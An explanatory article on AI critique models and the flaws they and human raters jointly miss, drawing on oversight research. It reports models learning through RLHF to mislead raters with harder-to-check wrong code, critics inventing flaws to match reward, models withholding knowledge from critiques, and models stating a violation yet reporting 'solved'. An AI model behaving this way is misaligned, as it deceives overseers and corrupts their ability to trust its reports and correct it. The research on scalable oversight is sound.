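# What AI critique models miss when they help human raters find flaws

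## What a critique model does and what counts as a blind spot

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and lists the flaws it finds in the answer. Its output is usually read by a rater, a person who judges AI outputs, often so that a developer can train a model on the judgments. Developers build critics because raters overlook flaws, some of them serious, but a critic can only help with the flaws it finds.

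### How ratings become training

Developers use many of these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Human ratings are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms.

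*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time calls it correct, and what score the automatic stand-in for the rater gives it. Training optimizes only the score. The rater is the weak point, because if raters regularly miss some kind of flaw, the score doesn't penalize it, and a model can gain by producing answers with that kind of flaw.

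Wen and colleagues observed this with two small models of about seven billion parameters each. In the programming half of the study, experienced Python users had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The share of correct programs barely rose. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and they could still pass all three to five tests that a rater typically wrote. Today's models are far larger, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

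Raters miss more errors when an answer is fluent and confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers marked after careful checking. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors, and the shortfall grew when the answer sounded assertive and shrank when it sounded unsure. The researchers concede that their own marks are not a neutral standard. They suggest, plausibly, that annotators look for shortcuts and so judge more by surface qualities than by anything that takes effort to check. Refusals, which are visible at once, lowered an answer's overall rating the most, while false statements, which raters have to look up, lowered it much less. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025)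 reports the same tendency in a small study with three rounds of evaluation, where evaluators relied more on form as the tasks became denser and let well-written wrong answers pass.

More time alone does not solve this. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code at OpenAI. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but they still missed many bugs that critics caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

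### Why a stated flaw is easier to judge

A critique model points the rater to a possible flaw in a particular part of an answer, so the rater can check that claim instead of searching the whole answer for anything that might be wrong. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues for critics on the grounds that verifying a bug takes less work than finding one.

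One of the artificial tasks shows the difference between checking a reported flaw and finding one. A model receives a logical formula made of many short clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The model must choose values that make every clause true. Suppose the answer sets g to true and both f and a to false, and the critic reports that the clause "not g, or f, or a" fails. The rater can check this by looking up three values, instead of going through the clauses one at a time.

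A critic saves a rater effort only on the flaws it reports. To confirm that no other clause fails, the rater must still read the whole formula. On some tasks, a critic saves no effort at all. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change. Judging the plan may require answering hard economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the climate.

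For code, the advantage seems to hold in practice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. The test contained only problems that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer finds problems that people have missed.

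### One case: the file-access function

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) prints a short example. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its full form and then raises an error under this condition:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

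The function can open files outside `/safedir`. It accepts `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, which is in another directory, because `startswith()` only compares characters and that path also begins with `/safedir`. The flaw is easy to miss because the function passes the tests that most people would try first, such as opening `/safedir/report.txt` and rejecting `/etc/passwd`.

CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained largely on code with bugs that people had inserted, commented on that line. The comment calls the check insecure and adds, "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." (A symlink is a file system entry that points to another file.) The comment also recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory.

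A rater can now make up a similarly named directory, run the function and see the flaw in about a minute. The rater keeps the comment and marks the answer down. In the experiments of McAleese and colleagues, the critic's comments were pre-filled on the rater's form, and raters could keep, reword or delete them, or add their own. Raters often kept or deleted comments but added new ones less often, so flaws that the critic left out may go unreported.

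The recommended function fixes the problem with similar names, but it does not stop symlinks unless the program first resolves them, and the conversion in ChatGPT's answer does not do that. The printed code also raises `FileAccessError`, which is not built into Python. Unless the program defines it elsewhere, a forbidden request will end in a different and confusing error. Access is still blocked, so the flaw is minor, but the printed comment does not mention it, and a rater who stopped after confirming the comment would have missed it too.

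### Misses, false alarms and blind spots

A miss is a real flaw that the critic does not report, such as the undefined error name, if nothing else in the program defines it. A false alarm is a reported flaw that does not exist. When the answer is code, researchers also call it a hallucinated bug. Nitpicks are a separate problem because they are true but hardly matter.

A critic can be measured by its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, and its precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 flaws and a critic makes 90 comments, of which 70 each identify a different real flaw and 20 are false alarms. Its recall is 70 out of 100, or 70%, and its precision is 70 out of 90, or about 78%.

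The two pull against each other. A critic that makes more claims will hit more real bugs and invent more false ones, as McAleese and colleagues found. A developer therefore has to choose a balance, and Trębacz and colleagues wrote theirs as a sum. The value of showing a comment is

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a correct comment saves the rater sixty minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment then saves time on average only if it has a better than 27% chance of being correct. A critic tuned to this rule will withhold comments with a 20% chance of being correct, and some of those would have identified real flaws. These misses result from a reasonable decision about the rater's time, and OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer for this reason.

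A blind spot is a kind of flaw that a critic misses much more often than it misses flaws on average, and keeps missing when asked again. A single miss is not enough, because language models usually generate text with some randomness, and a critic that overlooks one faulty path check may find it on the next attempt. A critic has a blind spot for faulty path checks if it misses them across many programs and repeated samples.

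Recall alone does not show whether a critic misses flaws at random or consistently misses one kind. For example, two critics might review answers with 100 flaws, 30 of which are omissions (things the answer should contain but does not). The first critic has a 70% chance of reporting any given flaw, independently each time. The second reports every visible flaw but never reports an omission. Both have an average recall of 70%. Pooling comments from repeated samples would reveal the difference, because the first critic would eventually report nearly every flaw while the second would still miss all 30 omissions.

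| Samples pooled | Flaws found, critic that misses at random (expected) | Flaws found, critic that never reports omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 91 | 70 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 70 |

The random critic has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of missing a given flaw in all three samples. The other critic always catches visible flaws and always misses omissions, no matter how many samples anyone draws. Real critics presumably lie between these extremes. A critic that catches half of the flaws 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time also has a recall of 70%, and pooling three samples would raise that to about 92%. Each extra sample can also add false alarms. Pooling is still realistic, since Saunders and colleagues showed their raters up to eight critiques of each answer.

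The critic in the example, which never reports omissions, would score 100% on a test with no omissions and 50% on a test where half the flaws are omissions. A single recall figure therefore depends on both the critic and the mix of flaws in the test, and it is little help in finding blind spots unless somebody breaks it down by kind of flaw.

Raters also miss flaws systematically. Saunders and colleagues warned that their measurements, which used human judgment as the standard, would be especially unreliable if raters did this. When a rater and a critic tend to overlook the same flaws, the critic adds less than one would expect from its recall.

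### Three causes of a miss

A critic may miss a flaw because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it never learned in training that `startswith()` ignores directory boundaries, rewording the request will not help it find a flaw that results from this. The remedy is a stronger model or external feedback, such as the result of running the code.

A critic may also know about a flaw but not put it into words. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by training one model both to write critiques and to act as a discriminator, which only gives a verdict on whether an answer is flawed. They then compared how well the verdicts and the critiques picked out the better of two answers. Where the verdicts do better, the model seems to have information that it leaves out of its critiques. However, a discriminator might instead be recognising the style of a writer whose answers are often poor, without knowing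 of any particular flaw. This kind of blind spot also includes suspicions that a critic withholds because they are too uncertain.

The remaining possibility is that the critic has the knowledge but does not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this by placing the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message clearly knows the arithmetic. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot", a more specific use of the term because it depends on who appears to have made the error rather than on the kind of error.

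The line between unstated and unapplied knowledge is not sharp, and a single miss seldom shows its cause. Studies of critics differ in which of the three causes they can isolate. Comparing a critic's verdicts with its critiques can provide evidence about unstated knowledge, and moving an error to a different position can provide evidence about unapplied knowledge. Counting misses alone cannot distinguish any of the three.

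What a study can measure also depends on where the flaws come from. A planted flaw is one that somebody put into an answer on purpose, so the right critique is known in advance. *Tampered ML* (2026), for example, inserts one realistic flaw into the design of a published machine-learning experiment. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side without knowing which is which, choose the sounder one, and then judge whether the inserted flaw was fair and consequential. Planting flaws makes recall easy to count and allows matched comparisons such as Tsui's. A model's own uncorrected errors give a less clear contrast. If the model also fails to correct such an error when the user appears to have made it, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it.

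Researchers cannot use planted flaws to establish how often a critic will fail in ordinary use, because people do not insert the same mistakes that models make. They need natural flaws, which a model or a person made unintentionally, but somebody has to find these first. McAleese and colleagues tested their critic on both kinds. Their natural bugs were ones that an earlier rater had already noticed and described, and were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs. A set collected this way leaves out the natural flaws that no rater noticed, which are the ones raters most need a critic to find.

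## Theoretical reasons to expect shared and lasting misses

We can't count flaws that nobody has found, but we can estimate how many a rater and a critic will both miss if we know how often each misses flaws and how much their misses overlap. There are also reasons to think that some of this overlap will remain even after both training and self-examination.

### When the rater and the critic miss the same flaw

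Suppose the rater, working alone, misses a share r of the flaws in a set of answers, and the critic misses a share c. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss a share rc. In general:

share that both miss = rc + φ√(r(1−r)c(1−c))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the rater's misses and the critic's, with each flaw scored 1 if missed and 0 if found. It is positive when the two tend to miss the same flaws and negative when the critic tends to find what the rater overlooks. The formula just rearranges the definition of a correlation, so any argument has to be about the size of φ.

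Take r = 0.4 and c = 0.3. Then rc is 0.12 and the square root is about 0.22.

| φ | Share of flaws that both miss | Share of the rater's misses that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 12% | 70% |
| 0.5 | about 23% | about 42% |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30% | 25% |

The joint share cannot exceed 30%, because the critic misses only 30% of the flaws. Its recall is 70% in every row, yet it catches from a quarter to all of the flaws the rater misses. A critic with higher average recall can even leave more flaws unnoticed. One with 70% recall and a φ of 0.5 leaves 23% of flaws unnoticed, while one with 50% recall and a φ of 0 leaves 20%.

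The usual reason for expecting a positive φ is that some flaws are harder than others for everybody. For example, suppose the rater misses 10% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones, while the critic misses 5% and 55%. If half the flaws are easy and half are hard, the averages are again 40% and 30%. Even if chance alone decides which flaws each of them misses within a group, both miss 0.5% of the easy flaws and 38.5% of the hard ones. They therefore both miss 19.5% of all flaws instead of 12%, and φ is about 0.33, although neither has influenced the other. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) estimates the size of this effect for language models tested on the card game Hanabi. A statistical model based only on accuracy and difficulty predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected from independence.

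A shared background may increase the overlap between the flaws a critic misses and those its raters miss. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed that we can't assume separately written versions of a program will fail independently, because programmers with the same training and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. A critic trained on human writing and human ratings has, in effect, learned from much of the same material as its raters.

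Making an advisory tool more accurate can do little for its users if the gains are on cases they handle nearly as well without it. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. In its example, which uses invented but realistic figures, nine in ten cancers are easy to detect and one in ten is difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones, and the reader who uses it misses 18.9% overall. If engineers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their original level, the share of all cancers it marks rises from about 90% to 95%, but the reader's misses only fall to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cancers raises the share marked to only about 93%, but lowers the reader's misses to 17.1%. The first change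 helps less because readers detect easy cancers nearly as well without a mark.

A real tool of this kind shared many of its users' misses. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the software. The software failed on most of the cancers that readers missed unaided. The trial had found no significant effect of the software on the share of cancers that readers caught.

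People and language models may differ much more than two programmers do, which would make φ small, and the evidence partly supports this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a φ of 0.41 between the errors of human panels and those of AI models, against 0.60 between two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.34 when people and models tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) also found weaker correlations in image classification between a person and a machine than between two people. These correlations are between verdicts on whole items, and critiques may behave differently. But if φ were 0.41 for critiques, the rater and critic in the example would both miss 21% of flaws, still much closer to the figure for φ = 0.5 than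 to the 12% under independence.

Measuring φ for critiques requires a list of flaws from a source other than the rater and the critic. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flag largely different paragraphs, but this doesn't show that φ is low, because comparing flagged passages leaves out whatever neither reviewer flagged. In the example with φ = 0.5, someone who collected only the flaws that the rater or the critic had reported would have 77 out of 100. None of those 77 would be a joint miss, so the calculated φ would be negative.

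Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the photograph study, four models caught an average of 44% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same fake about 10% of the time, but this happened with 39% of the fakes. The two-checker formula cannot predict this rate, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often a larger group will miss the same flaw. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a standard model of joint failure, given the plain correlation of right and wrong answers, predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 0.16% of the test problems. The actual figure was about 5%.

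### Flaws that leave no trace in the ratings

Training could in principle reduce the overlap by rewarding a critic for finding what raters overlook, but developers often rely on raters to judge which critiques are good.

If the critic reports a flaw and the rater confirms it, the critique earns a higher reward and the critic learns to report similar flaws. If the critic leaves out a flaw that the rater knows about, the rater can mark the critique down as incomplete. If the critic reports a flaw and the rater wrongly rejects the comment, the critic learns not to report similar flaws, which is one way it can end up with knowledge it does not state. If neither notices the flaw, the critique earns the same reward as if the answer were sound. The ratings then contain no sign of the flaw, so collecting more of them in the same way will not help.

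The same ratings also shape the answers that the critic reviews, since RLHF does not penalize flaws that raters overlook. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI agents that do AI safety research, the errors that survive training will resemble those that people miss, and that continued optimization could make errors progressively harder to notice.

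Suppose there are 100 flaws, 23 of which neither the rater nor the critic notices, as in the example with φ = 0.5. If training on the assisted ratings removes nine tenths of the other 77 and none of those 23, about 31 flaws remain. The answers are much better, but the assisted rater now misses 75% of the remaining flaws instead of 23%, so recall measured before training would be a poor guide to recall afterwards.

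This is an argument about incentives, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure its effect on critics. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which raters approved more wrong programs after RLHF, fits the part about answers. Extending the argument to critics is an inference, and it is weaker for flaws that a rater can confirm once they are pointed out. A critic may mention such a flaw only once in fifty attempts, but that comment earns a reward and training can build on it. Training then gives no signal only for flaws that the critic practically never mentions or that the rater cannot confirm even when told. The inference is therefore weak for the faulty path check, which a rater can verify in a minute, but may hold almost fully for a doubtful assumption in a long economic forecast.

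Developers can also get the missing signal elsewhere. They can reward a critic for reporting planted flaws, whether or not a rater would have noticed them, or for reporting flaws exposed by a failed software test or a rejected proof. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes researchers had inserted into papers. The 36 mistakes it missed are on record, so a developer could train on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several sources of known answers, including tasks that experts can judge but ordinary raters cannot, research problems whose solutions were published after the model's training data ended, and exercises in which one team has an AI hide errors for another team to find.

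This answer refutes the claim that critics can never learn about flaws their raters overlook, but it covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant and failures that a test triggers. Beyond those cases, a developer has to hope that skill at finding known flaws carries over to unknown ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this carry-over directly on tasks where nobody can judge the results. They also expect AI agents to make some mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test for deceptive behaviour the file name `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. People who plant flaws from their own experience are unlikely to include many mistakes of this sort. The training argument is therefore weakest for code and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers are plentiful, and strongest for work that people judge by overall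 plausibility.

### What a critic can learn by examining itself

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that a critic cannot discover one kind of blind spot by reflection if it gets no outside signal about it.

The model starts from a set of possible inputs. A perception map P turns each input s into a percept P(s), which is everything the system takes in from s. Two inputs s and s′ are equivalent for the system exactly when P(s) = P(s′), meaning the system cannot tell them apart. This equivalence divides the inputs into cells, which together form the system's discrimination partition. Mahran adds one axiom, that the system's behaviour depends on the input only through the percept. Behaviour therefore has the form E(P(s)), where E maps percepts to outputs.

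Anything the system computes from its percepts has the same value throughout a cell, because if P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) for any function g. This includes self-reports. If a system cannot tell s₁ from s₂, it gives the same self-report for both, so the report cannot indicate that they differ.

Mahran's own example is a judge of worked solutions. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge receives only the final answer, so it has ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer. If this judge is used as a critic and asked whether it has overlooked anything in a flawed solution that ends in 7, it will give the same reply as it would for the valid solution that ends in 7.

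Such a critic must also comment on the reasoning in both solutions or in neither. Commenting on both produces a false alarm, and commenting on neither misses the flaw. If one solution in ten is flawed, a comment has a 10% chance of being correct. In the earlier example based on Trębacz and colleagues' rule, a comment needed a 27% chance of being correct to be worth showing, so a critic tuned to that rule would miss every flawed solution.

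More samples from the same judge do not help, because they all group the solutions in the same way. In Mahran's model, adding an observer lets a group tell more inputs apart only if the new observer can distinguish some pair that no existing member can. A second judge that reads only the reasoning would do this, and the two judges together can distinguish all twenty solutions. A human rater who follows the reasoning would help just as much. The first judge and the rater would share the blind spot only if the rater also could not tell the valid solution from the flawed one.

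The corollary implies that the judge cannot work out from either solution alone that there is a difference it fails to detect. The judge can still give a true warning, such as "I do not check the reasoning", as long as the warning is the same for both solutions. A developer could build that warning in, or the system could have learned it from an earlier correction.

A more serious problem is that the corollary may not apply to language models at all. Mahran counts every route from input to output as perception, including plain copying, so a model that can repeat its input word for word separates that input from every other, however little it understands. Current models can easily repeat a short program, including its call to `startswith()`. Taken literally, the corollary therefore explains almost nothing about a critic that overlooks the faulty path check, because the critic's failure is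 one of competence. Mahran accepts this consequence and treats discrimination as necessary for competence but not sufficient. One can still apply the reasoning to part of the model. If the internal signal that drives the critique is identical for the faulty function and a correct one, the critique will be identical too. The theorem cannot show whether the signals are ever exactly identical, because that depends on the internals of the particular model.

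The model also leaves out several ways in which real critics get round their limits:

- **Side-by-side comparison.** A prompt that contains both solutions is a third input, and the corollary puts no limit on what the system makes of it. A critic that passes over `startswith()` on its own might notice the problem when it sees the corrected function next to it.
- **Tools.** A test result that comes back to the critic is new input. Alternatively, one can count the tool as part of the system, which may then have a finer partition. Either way somebody, or the critic itself, has to run a test that separates the two cases.
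- **Memory.** The axiom requires the same input to produce the same output every time, so it excludes a system that carries something over from one case to the next.
- **Partial or noisy discrimination.** The model's cells have sharp edges, whereas a real critic might object to 30% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. Mahran handles random sampling by counting the random seed as part of the input, but leaves open whether the results extend to discrimination that comes in degrees.

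Partial discrimination probably matters most for critics in use, because a developer can detect and strengthen a weak tendency to object. With enough samples of each solution, the difference between a 30% and a 10% objection rate would become clear. But to interpret that difference, the developer would have to know which solutions were flawed, and a critic examining itself lacks that information.

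## Flaws in summaries that raters found with AI help and flaws that models did not state

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave some raters an AI critic and had others work alone, a comparison that shows how many flaws rater and critic both miss. They also asked whether the critic stated all the flaws it could detect. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still study both questions in newer ones.

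### Raters with and without a critic

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or the duties of a government department. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each question had three summaries. The critic model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that readers would find hard to spot. That person recorded the intended flaw, so there was an answer key for the misleading summaries.

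Other raters then listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Half of them worked alone. The other half also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. Raters could click a critique to copy it into their form and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. Unassisted raters gave the model's own summaries an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 and found flaws in 54% of them, while assisted raters gave an average of 4.9 and found flaws in 78%. These figures don't establish that the extra flaws were real, because a rater who sees eight suggestions may accept some bad ones. The misleading summaries allow a firmer test, because their writers checked whether raters had found the intended flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was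 valid.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first two gains are well outside the margins of error, although the small sample gives the 18-point gain in intended flaws a standard error of about 7 points. The gain in novel critiques could be chance. Validity hardly changed, so the critic did not make raters noticeably less careful about what they accepted. But raters listed more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

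Raters missed 55% of the intended flaws even with the critic's help, compared with 73% when they worked alone. If the help never made a rater overlook a flaw, it let raters find about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. The 55% includes flaws missing from the critiques and flaws that the critiques included but raters did not take up.

AI help led a rater to the flaw in one published case but not in another. In the first, a misleading summary described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, with "judges" in place of "police service". The unassisted rater complained about two omissions and missed the false statement, while the assisted rater found it through the critic. In the second, the summary listed duties of the Isle of Man Treasury but left out the honest version's last sentence, which gave the total as almost 50, so a reader would take the short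 list to be complete. Neither rater noticed the omission. The assisted rater used only one of the critic's comments, a doubtful point about the customs division that the model had scored at 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness.

The Treasury case does not show that this critic generally missed omissions. Most of its critiques were about missing content, and assisted raters gained most in that category. Critiques about accuracy rose only modestly. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, with smaller gains in major and critical ones. But these figures count the flaws that raters listed, not the share of each kind of flaw that they found. A short summary of a long text leaves out many details, so a critic can nearly always find another small omission to report.

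Some of the misses were probably due to chance. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per answer without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each condition. The second four critiques helped nearly as much as the first four, which suggests that a ninth or tenth would also have helped, though some of the extra flaws may have been nitpicks.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. Summaries have no objective standard of quality, and raters comparing critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so a critic had little room to help, and the benefit might not carry over to harder work. The critic learned only by imitating critiques that people had written, without reinforcement learning, so it was unlikely to raise a flaw that no rater would have raised.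 Those people came from the same pool as the raters in the experiment, so there is good reason to expect the critic and the raters to miss some of the same flaws.

### Comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques

To find out whether a model detects flaws that it does not state, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers that each ability yields:

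- **Generator.** Take a single answer from the model and measure its quality.
- **Discriminator.** Take two answers to the same question, get the model's estimate of how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keep the one with the lower estimate.
- **Critique.** Take two answers, have the model criticise each, let a person judge whether the critiques are valid and how serious they are, and keep the answer with the less serious critique.

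Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. In 36% of answer pairs both will be right and in 16% both will be wrong, so the choice matters only in the other 48%. If choosing by the model's verdicts gives the right answer in nine tenths of these mixed pairs, accuracy rises to about 79%. If choosing by its critiques does so in seven tenths, accuracy rises to about 70%. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between these two accuracies, about 10 points here.

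A positive gap suggests that the model has knowledge it leaves out of its critiques. The model learned to give verdicts and write critiques in the same training, so any knowledge it uses for a verdict should also be available for a critique.

The sign of the gap depended on the task:

| Task | What a critique has to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Any flaw | Positive |
| Logical formulas (3-SAT) | A clause that fails | Positive |
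| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Reading-comprehension questions (RACE) | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

An appendix adds another negative case, the task of putting words in alphabetical order. On summaries, the gap stayed roughly constant across five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote better critiques, but their verdicts also improved, so the critiques did not catch up. The gap may have narrowed with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it widened on RACE.

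A model could leave some of its knowledge unstated even on a task where the gap is zero or negative, because the critique measure has a built-in advantage. Somebody checks each critique against the truth, which doesn't happen with verdicts. In the addition task, a model can guess that the third digit is wrong, and if it isn't, the checker discards the guess without penalty. Writing out a flaw may also help a model reason about the answer.

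Positive gaps are also open to doubt, since a discriminator may be recognising a writer's style instead of a flaw. Two other results from Saunders and colleagues are harder to explain this way. The gap was positive for the logical formulas, whose answers are lists of true and false values with no personal style. The researchers also tested whether their largest model could tell the honest summary from the misleading one when the same person had written both, so recognising the author would not help. The model's direct verdicts did better than scores based on its critiques. Generating more critiques narrowed the difference, but the improvement seemed to level off before closing it. The summary result is still not conclusive, because the critique scores came from the model's estimates of helpfulness, which may be higher for nitpicks than for serious flaws, and misleading summaries might share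 some other recognisable feature.

On code, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time even in the cases where a discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics can therefore report flaws that a discriminator's verdict misses.

Some knowledge may be impossible to state. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a certain photo does not show a dog. Saunders and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, which assumes that a model can put a problem into words. More recent protocols also depend on this assumption. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets somebody else check the claim. This protects raters from vague objections, but it also excludes sound suspicions that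 the critic cannot back up.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Developers now train critics with reinforcement learning, and the choice of reward affects whether a critic's stated reasons match its verdicts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to review mathematical proofs and score them. At first they rewarded it for using the right format and giving a score close to an expert's. But a model could then earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and making up the flaws. To prevent this, they trained another model to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the reward also depend on that rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the proof scores remained as accurate as before.

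So the improvement was entirely in the reasons. But the model that measured it had also supplied the reward. That model checked the flaws stated in a critique and did not look for missing ones, so the result is better evidence about false alarms than about misses. *Critique-RL* (2025) also reports good critiques after reinforcement learning, with 93.3% of a sample of 600 rated high-quality, but the sample contained only critiques that had helped a model correct a wrong answer.

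Outside code, the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 comparison is *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for which Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 proofs written by models and had mathematicians mark the errors. Other models then judged each proof and explained their verdicts. The researchers scored the verdicts alone, then scored them again, giving credit only if the explanation also agreed with the mathematicians' notes. A language model checked the explanations against the notes, and experts agreed with it 96.7% of the time.

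| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with an explanation that matched | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

Requiring a matching explanation lowered the rejection score by an average of 12.3 points across all eleven models. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked the right reason. In some of these cases the model may have detected the real flaw without stating it, but others were surely luck. A model that objects to a harmless step in an invalid proof gives the right verdict by accident, and GPT-5.5 was prone to such objections. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions or notation. Whether the model detected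 the real flaw or was lucky, a rater who checks the stated objection and finds nothing wrong with that step may well accept the invalid proof.

A model with a small gap can still be a poor critic. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points when its explanation had to match, but it had already accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. These rates are for hard cases, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had differed.

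Kong and colleagues also sorted the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. Of these, 74 contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 25 had structural errors such as incomplete arguments. The counts alone do not establish their conclusion that models struggle with flaws that require scrutiny of the whole argument, though it may be right. If two thirds of all the invalid proofs contained reasoning errors, a critic that missed flaws at random would produce much the same list. It is more telling that only 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had structural errors as their main fault. The model seems able to avoid these errors when it writes proofs but overlooks many of them when it reads proofs, which looks more like a failure to apply knowledge than a lack of it.

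Training can reduce these misses. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model and found that rewarding good explanations as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. After further training, they ran the model eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run did. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only 2 points. The test set had only 94 proofs, but repetition would be expected to help if the model missed some flaws by chance rather than every time.

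Conversely, a model can describe a flaw in its text and still give a verdict that reports none. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid version and an impossible one. The models had to report a status of "solved" or "cannot solve" and were not warned that a problem might be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports 27 replies, all from two Opus models, that state the violation but still give the status as "solved", so anyone who reads only the status will miss the flaw.

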